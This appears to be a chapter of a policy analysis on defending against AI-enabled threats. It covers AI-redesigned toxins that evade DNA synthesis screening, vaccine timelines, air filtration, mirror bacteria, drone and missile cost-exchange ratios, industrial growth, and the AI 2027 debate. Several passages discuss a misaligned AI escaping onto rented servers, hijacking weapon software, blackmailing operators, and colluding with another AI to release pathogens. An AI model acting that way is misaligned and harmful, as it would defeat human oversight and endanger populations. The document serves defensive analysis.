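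The results appeared in Science in October 2025 as *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*. The team produced about 76,000 designs based on 72 harmful proteins, according to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*. The screening software detected nearly all of the original proteins but missed many of the redesigned ones. When the team first sent redesigned versions of the poison ricin to four DNA companies, virtually all of the versions passed screening, according to The Tech (2025).

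The software's makers then repaired it. *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens* (Ticong, 2025) reports some of the detection rates, and the preprint *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues) reports the most important one.

| Stage | Designs tested | Share the software detected |
|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | All variants, one screening tool | About 23% |
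| Before the repair | Ricin variants, worst cases | 0% |
| After the repair | All variants, average of the tools | 72% |
| After the repair | Variants most likely to still work, average of the tools | 97% |

The 23 percent figure is for one tool and the 72 percent figure is an average, so the difference between them overstates the typical improvement. The 97 percent figure matters most, because a toxin that no longer works isn't a threat.

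This case is encouraging for a defending leader. Microsoft borrowed its approach from computer security, and the team wrote the fixes before announcing the flaw. The defense was software, so it cost little to copy. But about two years passed between the first tests and publication, and a capable follower might not have given the leader that much time.

#### What the repair left open

All of this work took place on computers, and nobody made the redesigned toxins to see whether they still worked. Researchers tried the same approach on harmless proteins in a separate laboratory study, and the results suggest that current design tools may not be good enough to both preserve a protein's function and get it past the repaired software.

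In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) then tested whether a customer could escape detection by ordering the DNA in short pieces. Two of the four repaired tools still detected such orders reliably. Of the other two, one missed too much and the other raised too many false alarms, but newer versions improved. The team expects this kind of screening to become less effective as design tools get better. Software that predicts what a protein does, rather than what its sequence resembles, would stay effective longer, but none is ready for everyday use.

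The software still missed 3 percent of likely working variants, but even imperfect screening can expose a persistent attacker, provided that somebody investigates the alarms and suppliers tell each other about them. If somebody orders 20 of these variants and each has an independent 3 percent chance of getting through, the chance that at least one gets through is 46 percent, but the software will also raise about 19 alarms.

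A customer can also go to a supplier with weaker checks, and Ticong notes that some don't screen orders at all. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* describes a 2024 test in which 36 of 38 companies were willing to fill a disguised order related to the 1918 influenza virus. The industry's trade group called the test misleading because the companies knew that the orders came from people connected to well-known MIT laboratories and had checked them correctly. The objection is reasonable, but it also means that a customer's affiliation can matter a great deal, and an attacker might fake one or work at such a laboratory.

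*Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* cites a cost of only £0.95 per order to check customers buying longer pieces of DNA, but it also lists cost as a major reason why more suppliers don't screen. A law requiring every supplier to screen would remove the advantage of not screening, and an AI leader could offer the verification software free. Both measures would probably do more good than raising the detection rate from 97 to 99 percent.

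So far hardly anyone seems to have tried to buy dangerous DNA. James Diggans of the DNA manufacturer Twist Bioscience said his company had referred orders to the police fewer than five times in ten years, according to Michigan Public's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* (2025). If that reflects the true number of attempts, a 1.4-fold improvement in amateurs' success adds little risk for now. The low count is less reassuring about a misaligned AI, which could make many attempts, or a secret state program, which wouldn't need to order from a commercial supplier.

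The design tools are also advancing faster than some experts expected. In April 2025 the US National Academy of Sciences said that AI tools could not design a self-replicating organism such as a virus from scratch. *ADAPT*, a 2026 proposal for detecting threats that AI makes possible, points out that in September 2025 researchers published the first working genomes generated entirely by AI. These genomes were for viruses that infect bacteria and were similar enough to natural ones for existing software to recognize them.

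### Where the time went in making a vaccine

If screening fails to prevent an attack, people need treatments or vaccines. The COVID-19 vaccines show how long those can take even when almost everything goes well. Moderna's is a good example because its main dates are public.

| Stage | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| From the virus's published sequence to a vaccine design | January 10–13, 2020 | 3 |
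| From the design to the first volunteer's injection | January 13 – March 16, 2020 | 63 |
| Early trials | March 16 – July 27, 2020 | 133 |
| Large trial and US authorization | July 27 – December 18, 2020 | 144 |

Moderna designed the vaccine in 3 of the 343 days, finishing before the United States had confirmed its first case. An AI that designed it instantly would have saved three days. By the time the vaccine was authorized, the official worldwide death count had passed 1.6 million.

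The large trial took months partly because it depended on volunteers catching the disease. Moderna enrolled about 30,000 people, gave half of them a placebo, and waited until 196 had fallen ill. AI can choose better vaccine candidates and doses, which might avoid a failed trial, and it can do much of the paperwork. But it can't observe a side effect before it appears or make volunteers catch the disease sooner. Regulators could accept less evidence in a worse emergency, or let researchers infect volunteers deliberately. But people would have to make those decisions, which would mean giving billions a less tested product.

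Half the world's people had received at least one dose of a COVID-19 vaccine by about November 2021, eleven months after the first authorizations. At the end of that year, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received one. Manufacturing was slow even though the US government had paid companies billions of dollars to start making doses before the trials ended. Conditions were also unusually favorable because scientists had studied related viruses for years, whereas four decades of work on HIV have still not produced a vaccine.

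In 2021 the G7 governments backed the *100 Days Mission*, which aims to have vaccines, tests and treatments ready within 100 days of recognizing a new threat. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international fund that leads much of the vaccine work, asked for $3.5 billion over five years. The plan depends mostly on preparation. Scientists would develop and test prototype vaccines for each family of viruses likely to cause a pandemic, then adapt one when a new member of the family appears. AI could greatly help design the prototypes. But an attacker could choose or design a pathogen outside those families, and the 100 days don't include the time needed to vaccinate most people.

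#### Earlier warning

The table measures time from when scientists published the sequence, but the virus had been spreading for weeks by then. Detecting the virus sooner would have helped as much as developing a vaccine faster. If infections double every week, a warning two weeks earlier comes when there are a quarter as many infections.

Laboratories can look for new pathogens by sequencing all the genetic material in sewage or in swabs from travelers, instead of testing for particular diseases. AI could help pick out suspicious sequences among billions of ordinary ones. Some evidence suggests that sampling travelers works. During the winter of 2021–22, a program at four US airports found one new version of the COVID virus a week before anyone else in the country reported it, and another about six weeks before. However, the program was looking for variants of a known virus, which are much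 easier to find than an unknown virus. Such monitoring would be most valuable against a pathogen that spreads widely before it makes people ill, as HIV did for decades before doctors noticed it in 1981.

### Barriers that don't depend on the pathogen

Masks and air filters also work on unfamiliar viruses, so their makers don't need to run a new trial for each disease. The main kinds of barrier are already on sale, and researchers have measured their effects.

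| Barrier | Measured or rated performance | Approximate price |
|---|---|---|
| Reusable half-mask respirator | Wearer inhales about a tenth of the particles in the air, if it fits | $30 |
| Home-built air cleaner (a fan taped to four filters) | Cleans 600 to 850 cubic feet of air a minute | $75 |
| Far-ultraviolet lamp, whose light kills microbes and is thought to be much safer for people than ordinary germicidal light | Cut airborne bacteria in a test room by 98% within five minutes | Hundreds of dollars or more |

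Respirators are the quickest countermeasure to introduce. In 2020 a hospital network in Pittsburgh gave its staff reusable ones and reduced its need for disposable masks by about 95 percent within a month. The United States has roughly 55 million essential workers, so giving each a $30 respirator would cost about $1.65 billion. Workers would need to receive the respirators before an outbreak, however. When COVID-19 arrived, the national stockpile held only about 1 percent of the masks officials thought a severe pandemic would require, and manufacturers could not make up the difference for months.

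Cleaning a classroom's air is also cheap. One home-built cleaner gives a 9,000-cubic-foot classroom the equivalent of four air changes an hour (600 × 60 / 9,000). US health officials recommend at least five, so two cleaners are enough. If the country's 50 million public school students sit in about two million classrooms, equipping every classroom this way would cost around $300 million, plus electricity and new filters.

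Installation has been much slower than one would expect from these prices. By early 2022, two years into the pandemic and with plenty of federal money available, only about 28 percent of US public schools reported using high-efficiency filters in classrooms. About 39 percent had replaced or upgraded their ventilation systems. Even a program planned by AI would need school boards to approve it and workers to carry it out.

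There is also less evidence that barriers prevent disease than that they clean the air. A randomized trial in four Australian care homes, published in 2025, tested an older kind of germicidal ultraviolet light. Homes had about 9 percent fewer respiratory infections while using it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Residents may have caught infections in rooms without the lamps. No such trial can show how a whole society would fare with clean air almost everywhere, which is what a leader would be trying to create.

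#### Using barriers to gain time

A barrier's effect on an epidemic depends on how much of the spread happens where the barrier is. Let *R* be the number of people each case infects, *c* the share of infections that happen in protected places, and *e* the share of those that the barrier prevents. Each case then infects

*R* × (1 − *ce*)

others. For a disease with an *R* of 3 and barriers that prevent 80 percent of infections where they are present, protecting half of all transmission lowers the number to 1.8. Protecting three quarters lowers it to 1.2. To get it below 1 and end the epidemic, the barriers would have to cover more than 83 percent of transmission, which would be very hard because people infect each other at home.

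Even barriers that fall short of this could slow an outbreak enough for a vaccine to arrive in time. Suppose an outbreak begins with 100 cases and each round of infection takes five days, so there are 20 rounds in 100 days. If each case infects 1.8 others, the twentieth round would have about 13 million cases, compared with fewer than 4,000 if barriers cut that rate to 1.2. A vaccine that took 100 days would come too late for many people in the first outbreak but early enough for nearly everyone in the second. Barriers and fast vaccines are therefore much more useful together than separately.

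### Mirror bacteria: deciding not to build

Some biological threats might defeat both barriers and vaccines. Many biological molecules exist in only one of two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves. All known organisms build their proteins from left-handed components and their DNA from right-handed ones. A *mirror bacterium* would be made of the mirror-image forms of these molecules. Nobody has made one, and evolution can't produce one from existing life, but some researchers had begun early work toward it.

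In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, 38 scientists called for that work to stop (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024). They argue that immune systems recognize microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might barely respond to a mirror bacterium, which could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants. Viruses that prey on bacteria couldn't infect it, and many other predators might be unable to eat it, so it could persist in soil and water and keep infecting people. Some of the scientists had hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves, and most were skeptical of the danger at first.

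They considered several defenses against mirror bacteria, including mirror-image antibiotics and resistant crops, and concluded that these would protect only a fraction of what was at risk. The main problem is that nobody could apply such defenses across all the world's ecosystems while the bacteria spread and evolved. An air filter would protect the people in a building but not the crops they eat. In the Lag-Attack-Defense model, the defense time is effectively infinite, so no lead would be long enough.

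Adamala and colleagues recommend that nobody create mirror bacteria, even with built-in safeguards, unless compelling new evidence shows that the danger is small. They also want governments to prevent anyone from making key components, such as a complete mirror genome, and to consider monitoring purchases of some materials. The aim is to ensure that anyone trying to make the bacteria would face many slow, expensive and difficult steps. They would allow research to continue on related molecules that could become medicines.

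Scientists are trying to prevent the capability to create mirror microbes from being developed, which is possible because it is still far away. This differs from hardening, which would fail, and from preemption, because there is no project to strike. The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* gives an estimate of 10 to 30 years and about half a billion dollars. Advanced AI might shorten that time considerably, though nobody knows by how much.

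Think Global Health argues that scientists' restraint has to become law, because it is hard to see how anyone could stop a determined person once the technology existed. A misaligned AI would not feel bound by the law either, but it would still need a well-equipped laboratory and unusual materials, so rules that already made those hard to get would hinder it too. The case also supports the narrower reading of the single domain theorem, since the protection here comes from controlling the steps that come before the weapon.

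### Is biology offense-dominant?

*On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) argues that biological defense will be "later and weaker" than offense even with the best AI on both sides. It gives three reasons. Microbes can spread widely before anyone can develop and distribute a countermeasure. Repairing a living body is harder than damaging it, and only the defender has to worry about safety. An attacker can choose any one method, so a defender has to be ready for all of them.

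For vaccines and treatments, the COVID-19 record supports the first two reasons. Safety trials took up most of the time before authorization, and an attacker has no reason to run any. The third reason is correct about vaccines and screening for known sequences, but much less convincing for barriers, because a respirator doesn't have to be designed for the particular virus an attacker chooses.

Barriers against infection also have limits. Filters, respirators and ultraviolet lamps protect against pathogens that travel through the air, which are probably the most likely to cause a fast pandemic. They do little against a pathogen that spreads through food, water, insects or crops. People also have to know that an outbreak has begun and wear respirators correctly.

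Biology still looks offense-dominant if the balance is a ratio of costs. Respirators for American essential workers and air cleaners for American classrooms would together cost nearly $2 billion, and protecting the rest of the world would cost many times more. An attack might cost a small fraction of that. But a rich country can easily afford $2 billion, and the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that COVID-19 would cost the United States about $16 trillion. If governments were willing to pay, an unfavorable ratio alone would not prevent a leader from securing its position against airborne attacks.

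Time is a more serious obstacle. Suppose that equipping enough buildings takes five years and that a follower needs six months to turn a dangerous capability into an attack. If the work begins only when the leader's AI reaches that capability, the leader must be more than 54 months ahead, which is hardly realistic. If it begins three years earlier, the required lead falls to 18 months. The necessary filters and respirators already exist, so governments could start before any AI can design a pandemic, and each month of earlier work shortens the required lead by a month.

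## Physical force: drones, missile defense and industrial capacity

A leader that had secured the world's software and protected people from engineered diseases would still have to stop drones and missiles. Real prices and wartime results are available for these weapons. Military analysts often use the *cost-exchange ratio*, which is the cost of stopping one attacking weapon divided by the cost of that weapon. If both sides have equal budgets, a ratio above one favors the attacker.

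### What it costs to stop a drone

The Shahed is a propeller-driven attack drone that Iran designed and Russia now builds in large numbers. It can fly about 2,000 kilometers and explodes on impact. *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia's Drone Strikes*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, assumes a price of $35,000 per drone and cites estimates from $20,000 to about $80,000. Phenomenal World (2026) cites an unverified figure of $4,000 for one built in Iran.

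Defenders have used weapons with very different prices against it. A PAC-3, the most advanced missile for the American Patriot system, costs more than $3 million. The Sting, a Ukrainian drone that intercepts other drones, costs about $2,500, according to Just Security's *How Ukraine Became a Drone Superpower*.

| Price of the Shahed | Ratio with a $3 million missile | Ratio with a $2,500 interceptor drone |
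|---|---|---|
| $4,000 | 750 | 0.63 |
| $20,000 | 150 | 0.13 |
| $35,000 | 86 | 0.07 |
| $80,000 | 38 | 0.03 |

At every price in the table, the missile costs more than the Shahed it destroys, while the interceptor drone costs less. The table assumes that every shot hits, but the result doesn't depend much on that. If only one Sting in four hit, stopping a $35,000 Shahed would cost $10,000, for a ratio of 0.29. The table also leaves out radars and crews, which the defender pays for even when there is no attack.

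Russia launched more than 54,000 Shahed-type drones in 2025. Using one PAC-3 missile against each would have cost $162 billion, compared with $135 million for one Sting interceptor drone against each.

Some air defense officers think the ratio of interceptor cost to missile cost is the wrong measure. Modern War Institute's *The Indispensable Interceptor* argues that defenders should compare the interceptor's cost with the loss it prevents. Suppose a missile has a 5 percent chance of wrecking a $200 million power station. The expected loss is $10 million, so firing a $4 million interceptor is worthwhile even if the missile cost only $1 million.

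A defender can make the right decision about whether to fire every time and still run out of interceptors. Lockheed Martin built about 600 PAC-3s in 2025, while Ukraine alone used about 700 in four winter months. When Iran launched hundreds of Shaheds at the Persian Gulf states in March 2026, their interceptor stocks also fell quickly. Fox News' *Iranian drone attacks strain US air defenses as Ukraine pitches low-cost interceptors* reports that American and allied forces were using Patriot missiles there. For a leader, the number of interceptors that factories can deliver may matter more than their price.

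### How fast each side adapted in Ukraine

Ukraine's defenses against drones got worse in 2025 and then recovered. *As Russia breaks air attack record, Ukraine's interception rate climbs to 90%* (Kossov, 2026) reports that the rate rose from 80.2 percent in December to 90 percent in March. Cheap interceptors were an important reason. By early 2026 Ukrainian companies could build up to 1,000 a day, and in February interceptors accounted for 70 percent of the Shaheds shot down around Kyiv. Engineers worked alongside combat units and could return a modified drone to the front within weeks.

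Russia responded with jet-powered Shaheds, which it used heavily against Kyiv from late summer. They are faster, and the newest also fly higher, so many existing interceptor drones struggled against them. Ukraine also had to use fighter jets, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine intercepting more Russian Geran-4 jet-powered drones, General Staff says*.

The table shows how quickly Ukraine recovered. Its figures come from President Zelenskyy and the Ukrainian General Staff, as reported in UNN's *Zelenskyy stated that the interception rate of jet-powered "Shaheds"...* (2026) and two UA.News articles, *Defense forces shot down more than 4,800 Russian drones in October 2026* (2026) and *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones*. Nobody independent has checked these figures, and a government at war has reasons to report good results.

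| Period in 2026 | Jet-powered Shaheds stopped | Slower drones stopped |
|---|---|---|
| September | 55% | Over 90% |
| October | 66% | 89% |
| November 22–28 | 77% | 91% |

Ukraine's air defenses therefore recovered much of their lost effectiveness in about two months. But in the November week, jets still made up about 60 percent of the drones Russia launched and nearly 80 percent of those that got past the defenses. *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that 255 jets got through, compared with roughly 70 other drones.

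Many drones can also get through when a defender intercepts most of them. In October 2026 Ukraine failed to stop about 1,600 of the 6,473 Shaheds that Russia launched. In the 27 months to December 2024, according to CSIS's data, Russia launched about 14,700 attack drones, and about 10 percent, or roughly 1,500, reached their targets. About as many may have gotten through in October 2026 as in those 27 months, although some of the October drones probably crashed or missed.

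When a defense already intercepts most drones, small changes in the interception rate greatly change the attacker's cost per hit. If a drone costs $35,000 and one in ten gets through, each hit costs the attacker $350,000, which is CSIS's estimate for Russia. Raising the interception rate from 90 to 95 percent would double the cost per hit to $700,000, while a drop to 80 percent would halve it to $175,000.

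How quickly each side adapts matters too. Suppose an attacker introduces a new kind of drone every six months and the defender needs four months to counter it. The defender is then exposed two thirds of the time. If the leader's AI cut that to one month, the defender would be exposed one sixth of the time. But if a follower's AI let the attacker introduce a new drone every six weeks, the defender would again be exposed two thirds of the time. Designing a counter faster helps only if factories can switch to producing it quickly, which Ukraine's small companies seem unusually good at.

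#### Ballistic missiles

*Ukraine's sky has two kinds of threats now* (Zoria, 2026) describes ballistic missiles as the gap in a defense that catches most slow drones. They arrive at several times the speed of sound, and cheap interceptors can't reach them. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October* (2026) lists only 11 Iskander-M and KN-23 ballistic missiles among the targets intercepted. From September through most of November, Ukraine stopped 26 ballistic and hypersonic missiles, just 8 percent of those launched, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine intercepted only 8% of Russian ballistic missiles in recent months* (2026). That means about 300 got through.

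A shortage of interceptors probably explains part of this, since Zelenskyy was pressing allies for overdue deliveries in November. But it may not explain all of it, because about 90 percent of Iskander-M missiles had also reached their targets in CSIS's data to the end of 2024. A Patriot battery can protect only a small area from ballistic missiles, so Russia could aim most of its missiles elsewhere.

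### Have drones helped attackers or defenders hold ground?

*Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (Calcara et al., 2022) concluded that drones had not given attackers a general advantage, made weak states equal to strong ones, or ended close combat. Before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, many people thought drones would make attacking easier. In 2020 Azerbaijan had used them to destroy Armenian tanks and air defenses, and then captured much of Nagorno-Karabakh. The paper examined that war and the fighting in Libya and Syria, and described air warfare as a contest between hiding and finding. Drones did well against armies that were bad at hiding or had weak air defenses. Against competent defenders, they were vulnerable to missiles and jamming and needed support from other forces.

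The ground war in Ukraine supports the first claim. Small drones carrying a camera and a bomb cost $300 to $400, and Ukraine's output rose from a few thousand in 2022 to about 3 million in 2025. Analysts at the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, estimated in early 2025 that small drones caused 60 to 70 percent of Russia's equipment losses. Drones can find and hit troops gathering for an attack more easily than troops in shelters. Russia captured less than 1 percent of Ukraine's territory in 2025, despite having the larger army.

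Drones sometimes help the attacker. In early 2025, Russian drones attacked the main supply road to Ukrainian troops holding part of Russia's Kursk region, which helped Russia retake the area. Drones therefore seem to make movement dangerous for both sides. A defender usually needs to move less, but still has to bring in food and replacements.

Recent events fit the claim about weak and strong states less well. Ukraine spends less than half as much as Russia on its military but has fought Russia for more than four years, though with a great deal of foreign help. In June 2025 it smuggled 117 small drones into Russia by truck and attacked bombers at several airfields. The drones cost about $117,000 in total, not counting a year and a half of planning. Ukraine said they damaged or destroyed more than 40 aircraft worth over $7 billion, but American officials thought the number of aircraft was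 about half that. The operation shows that a follower may be able to get around a country's air defenses by launching from inside them.

The evidence from Ukraine is moderately encouraging for a leader that wants to protect territory, because an invading army of drones and robots would face cheap drones too. It is less encouraging for protecting cities and power stations, because an attacker only needs to destroy them, not hold them.

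### Can anyone stop a few nuclear warheads?

A country can survive a conventional campaign in which 10 percent of the weapons get through, but a single nuclear weapon that gets through is a disaster.

In 1983 President Reagan proposed a defense that would make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete." His Strategic Defense Initiative, which critics called Star Wars, studied lasers, particle beams and thousands of small interceptors in orbit. In 1985 Paul Nitze, one of his advisers, set the test that adding defense had to be cheaper than adding enough missiles to overcome it, which is essentially a cost-exchange ratio. The program spent roughly $30 billion in ten years without building a system that could pass that test, and the Clinton administration ended it in 1993.

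The United States later built a much smaller defense, with 44 interceptors in Alaska and California, intended for a few missiles from a country such as North Korea. It has hit its target in slightly more than half of its tests. If each interceptor has a 55 percent chance of hitting, and the defender fires four at each of ten warheads, each warhead has about a 4 percent chance of surviving (0.45⁴), and the chance that at least one gets through is 34 percent. This assumes that misses are independent, but a decoy that fools one interceptor may fool all four. A light balloon can serve as a decoy because, with no air in space to slow it down, it travels along the same path as a heavy warhead.

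An interceptor in orbit could avoid the decoys by hitting a missile before it releases them, while its engines are still burning. But the engines burn for only a few minutes, and the interceptors keep circling the Earth, so nearly all of them are too far away at any moment. In a 2025 study of missile defense, the American Physical Society estimated that stopping ten modern North Korean missiles launched close together might take about 16,000 interceptors in orbit. Stopping twenty would take roughly twice as many. The society also found that reliably stopping even a small number of fairly simple missiles remained very hard.

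In May 2025, the Congressional Budget Office estimated that building an orbiting system to stop one or two North Korean missiles and running it for 20 years would cost between $161 billion and $542 billion, even after a large fall in launch prices. At the low end, that is about $80 billion for each missile it could stop. Assuming such a missile costs $100 million, the defense would cost about 800 times as much as the missile.

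Better AI could help separate warheads from decoys and would make quick decisions easier, but it couldn't change where the satellites are when a missile launches. Much cheaper manufacturing could lower the price of missile defense, but it would also lower the price of missiles.

A government could also deliver a bomb without a missile. Fearon suggests in Kreps and colleagues that it could hide small nuclear devices in a rival's cities in advance, perhaps with the help of drug smugglers. A leader's AI would then have to find every device.

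Rivals might also attack to stop a leader from building a complete missile defense, just as they might to stop a disarming strike. Hendrycks and colleagues list such a defense among possible "superweapons," and note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. Launching thousands of interceptors would take years, and everyone could see it happening. A leader facing a large nuclear power should therefore expect to keep relying on deterrence, and build missile defenses only against small arsenals and accidental launches.

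### Can a leader outgrow the problem?

Even if stopping a drone costs 86 times as much as the drone itself, a defender with 100 times the attacker's budget can stop every drone, provided it can get enough missiles. Some writers think AI could create this kind of gap between countries' budgets.

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) considers an economy in which AI and robots do all the work. Building twice as many factories today would achieve little, because there wouldn't be enough workers to staff them. If factories could also make their own workers, most of their output could go into building more factories. Using 2017 American data on what each of 402 industries buys from the others, Binder calculates that a fully automated economy could double its output about once a year. Including construction delays, the doubling time is still well under two years. If the economy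 reinvests only half its output, the doubling time is 20 months.

If two economies start equal and grow at the same rate, but one begins *L* months earlier, its output is larger by a factor of

2^(*L*/*T*)

where *T* is the doubling time in months.

| Head start | Advantage if output doubles every 12 months | Advantage if output doubles every 20 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
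| 2 years | 4 times | 2.3 times |
| 5 years | 32 times | 8 times |

These advantages are large by historical standards but small next to the ratios for missile defense. Even with yearly doubling, the leader would need a head start of more than six years to afford a ratio of 86 to one against a rival that started equal, and almost ten years to afford 800 to one. Against a much smaller follower, the leader may already have the advantage it needs. North Korea's economy is roughly a thousandth the size of America's, which is why the United States can consider a system with such an unfavorable ratio.

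*Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, suggests that a lead could widen because growth may speed up as an economy gets larger. Suppose two economies of size 60 and 40 don't trade, and each grows at a rate proportional to its size. If the larger starts at 10 percent a year, the ratio between them rises from 1.5 to 2 after five years and to 6 after nine. The formula can't hold for long, because it makes the larger economy infinite after ten years.

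Forethought calls its argument speculative and adds two conditions:

- The leader, or its trading bloc, needs more than half of world output. Otherwise everyone else can trade with one another and grow faster. The United States has about a quarter now, though Forethought thinks a lead in AI could raise that to about 70 percent.
- The leader has to keep others from copying its technology. This would be hard, because most of the world's factories and workers are in other countries, and American AI companies would earn a great deal by helping them.

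Forethought also sets aside the possibility that other countries would use force to stop the leader. This omission is serious if a leader chooses this strategy to avoid war, because the leader would have to cut off trade and pull steadily ahead while its rivals could still attack.

#### Construction takes longer than a short lead

Binder expects the existing economy to take several years to double for the first time, because it has few robots and too few of the machine tools that make them. Electricity generation would take about four years to double. The yearly doubling in the table therefore applies to a later stage, and a lead of a few months might end before that stage begins.

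*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) reports that, with unlimited money, a new factory takes 6 to 9 months to build in China and usually more than two years in Western countries. Converting an existing American car plant takes 6 to 10 months. War has made production grow much faster than usual, but not instantly. American output of fighter planes grew 2.8-fold a year in World War II, and synthetic rubber took four years to become a large industry.

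Location could therefore cancel a lead in AI. Suppose an American leader reaches the necessary capability six months before a Chinese follower, and each starts building a robot factory as soon as it has that capability. If the American factory takes 24 months to build and the Chinese one takes 9, the Chinese factory opens in month 15, nine months before the American one. The leader could start production between months 6 and 10 if it converted car plants instead.

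Denain and Rivière estimate that if demand for robots surged at the end of 2027, the world could be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoid robots a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. Precision gears would be a major limit, since current supplies are enough for only about 500,000 robots a year. The forecast assumes that people run the factories and that robots don't build robots, so production might grow faster with advanced AI. But a leader can't count on new factories to protect it during a six-month lead. Industrial growth looks more useful for keeping a lead of several years.

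### Followers without factories

The same delays would slow a misaligned AI trying to build an army. An AI that has escaped onto rented servers owns no factories, so it must build them, take over existing ones or buy what it needs. Fearon notes that turning even a brilliant design for a drone swarm into a weapon takes production lines and thousands of small decisions.

Large factories are also easy to see. Denain and Rivière estimate that making 10 million humanoid robots a year would take about 110 million square feet of factory space, and around 40,000 people to build it. A government that watched for such projects would probably have months to ask who owned them, and could shut down a suspicious one by ordinary legal means.

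Small drones are the main exception. Ukraine's drone industry started in workshops, and more than 500 companies now take part. At $350 each, 10,000 small drones cost $3.5 million, which a criminal group could afford. That many drones couldn't conquer a country, but they could kill many people or damage a power grid. Controlling the supply of parts may work better than looking for the workshops, since almost 89 percent of Ukrainian drone makers depend on Chinese components. Governments could require sellers of motors and flight controllers to report unusually large orders, much as DNA suppliers screen their orders.

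A follower may not need to make weapons if it can take over existing ones through their software. In 2018 the US Government Accountability Office reported that testers had found serious weaknesses in nearly all the major American weapon systems they tested between 2012 and 2017. In one case, two people got into a system in an hour and had full control of it within a day. The weapons tested were still in development, and the military has had years to fix the weaknesses, but attackers now have much better tools.

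The usual safeguard is to disconnect the most dangerous weapons from outside networks, but Fearon admits he doesn't know what could be done about an AI able to manipulate or blackmail the people who operate the weapons. Requiring several people to approve a launch would help, because the AI would have to get all of them to cooperate without any of them reporting it.

Industrial growth makes this problem worse. If a leader's ten million robots all accept updates from one supplier, a single intrusion could turn them all against the leader. The leader could reduce that danger by using several suppliers with unrelated software, giving each robot an off switch that no update can disable, and keeping its weapons under separate control. These precautions would lower efficiency somewhat, but they would be much harder to add once the robots are in use.

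## Scenarios, war games and expert judgment

Most of the evidence so far concerns one kind of weapon or target at a time. A capable attacker would probably combine several, and there is no test or historical record of an AI doing that. Scenarios and war games are attempts to study such combined attacks. Scenario writers work out step by step how an attack might go, while war game players take the roles of some of the parties and make decisions as the crisis develops.

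Scenarios, war games and expert judgment can show where informed people expect a defense to fail, but not how often it would. If eight of ten teams in a war game lose because they can't tell who attacked them, governments should probably work on identifying attackers. But that result wouldn't mean a real government would fail 80 percent of the time, because the designers chose both the attack and the players. Each added detail also makes a written scenario less likely to come true. CFG, a European think tank, says its five scenarios for advanced AI are meant to clarify how different assumptions lead to different problems, not to predict an outcome.

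### The dispute over AI 2027

*AI 2027* has two endings. In the darker one, a misaligned AI wins the American government's trust and joins forces with a misaligned Chinese AI, and the two build a huge robot economy. In mid-2030 they release a dozen quietly spreading pathogens in major cities, activate them with a chemical spray, and use drones to kill the survivors.

Vitalik Buterin replied in July 2025 with *My response to AI 2027*, an essay on his website. He mainly objects that only one side in the scenario benefits from superhuman technology. The scenario includes cures for cancer and aging by 2029, yet people's defenses in 2030 are about as good as today's. He argues that if the strongest AI can turn fields and forests into factories by then, the second-strongest can install sensors, lamps and filters in buildings.

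Buterin gives rough figures for airborne disease. Cleaner air might reduce transmission fourfold, telling people immediately that they are infected might reduce it threefold, and strengthening the immune system might reduce it by a factor of 1.5. Together, these measures would reduce transmission 18-fold, just enough to stop the growth of the worst-case plague he described in 2024, in which each case infects 18 others. But this assumes that the measures reach everyone. If cleaner air covered only half of all transmission, the total reduction would be about sevenfold and each case would still infect 2.5 others.

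He is more confident about software, where he still expects better bug finders to favor defenders in the end. If a hundred million superintelligent copies can't write secure code for the systems that keep people alive, he says, then superintelligence is less powerful than the scenario depicts. This is a good argument that secure code could be written, but it leaves open who would install it. Against manipulation, he would give each person an AI that works only for them, so that nobody has to face a superhuman persuader alone.

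Buterin doesn't claim that people would win such a war easily. He wants attacks to have a high chance of at least partly failing, so that an AI in a comfortable position would not risk one. Even this depends on three conditions:

- The attacking AI does not already control everyone who runs the world's physical defenses.
- It can't hack all of those defenses at once.
- It doesn't control information so completely that nobody wants to prepare.

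He thinks defense becomes unrealistic when one project gets very far ahead of all the others. He would therefore rather "armor the sheep" than rely on a dominant power to "hunt down all the wolves."

#### Can defenders be six months behind?

Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the work on *AI 2027*, reposted the essay with his comments as *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025). He agrees that armor is better where it is feasible, but points out that societies deal with murder by catching murderers, because giving everyone body armor would be impractical. He thinks some AI threats are similar. He also thinks it matters most that the most powerful AIs at any given time are aligned, and that it may be acceptable for less powerful ones to be misaligned.

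Kokotajlo also concedes that a rival with an aligned AI could block any particular attack, including a biological one, if it prepared carefully. But he doubts whether such a rival would be close enough to the leader. He fears that defenders six months behind would lose, because the stronger AI could think of a strategy they had missed or sabotage their countermeasures. He would be more hopeful if several companies were within three months of the leader, but he expects that aligning an AI would set a company back by more than that. Strong defenses against particular attacks might not be enough either, since France could have a power grid that nobody can hack and still lose to a robot army from American and Chinese factories.

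Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, answered that a six-month delay seems fine because rolling out large-scale physical infrastructure takes years. He seems to mean that a takeover would be slow for the same reason. The evidence on robot factories supports him if the attacker needs an army, but it gives him little support if the attacker uses a pathogen, which needs a laboratory and then spreads without factories.

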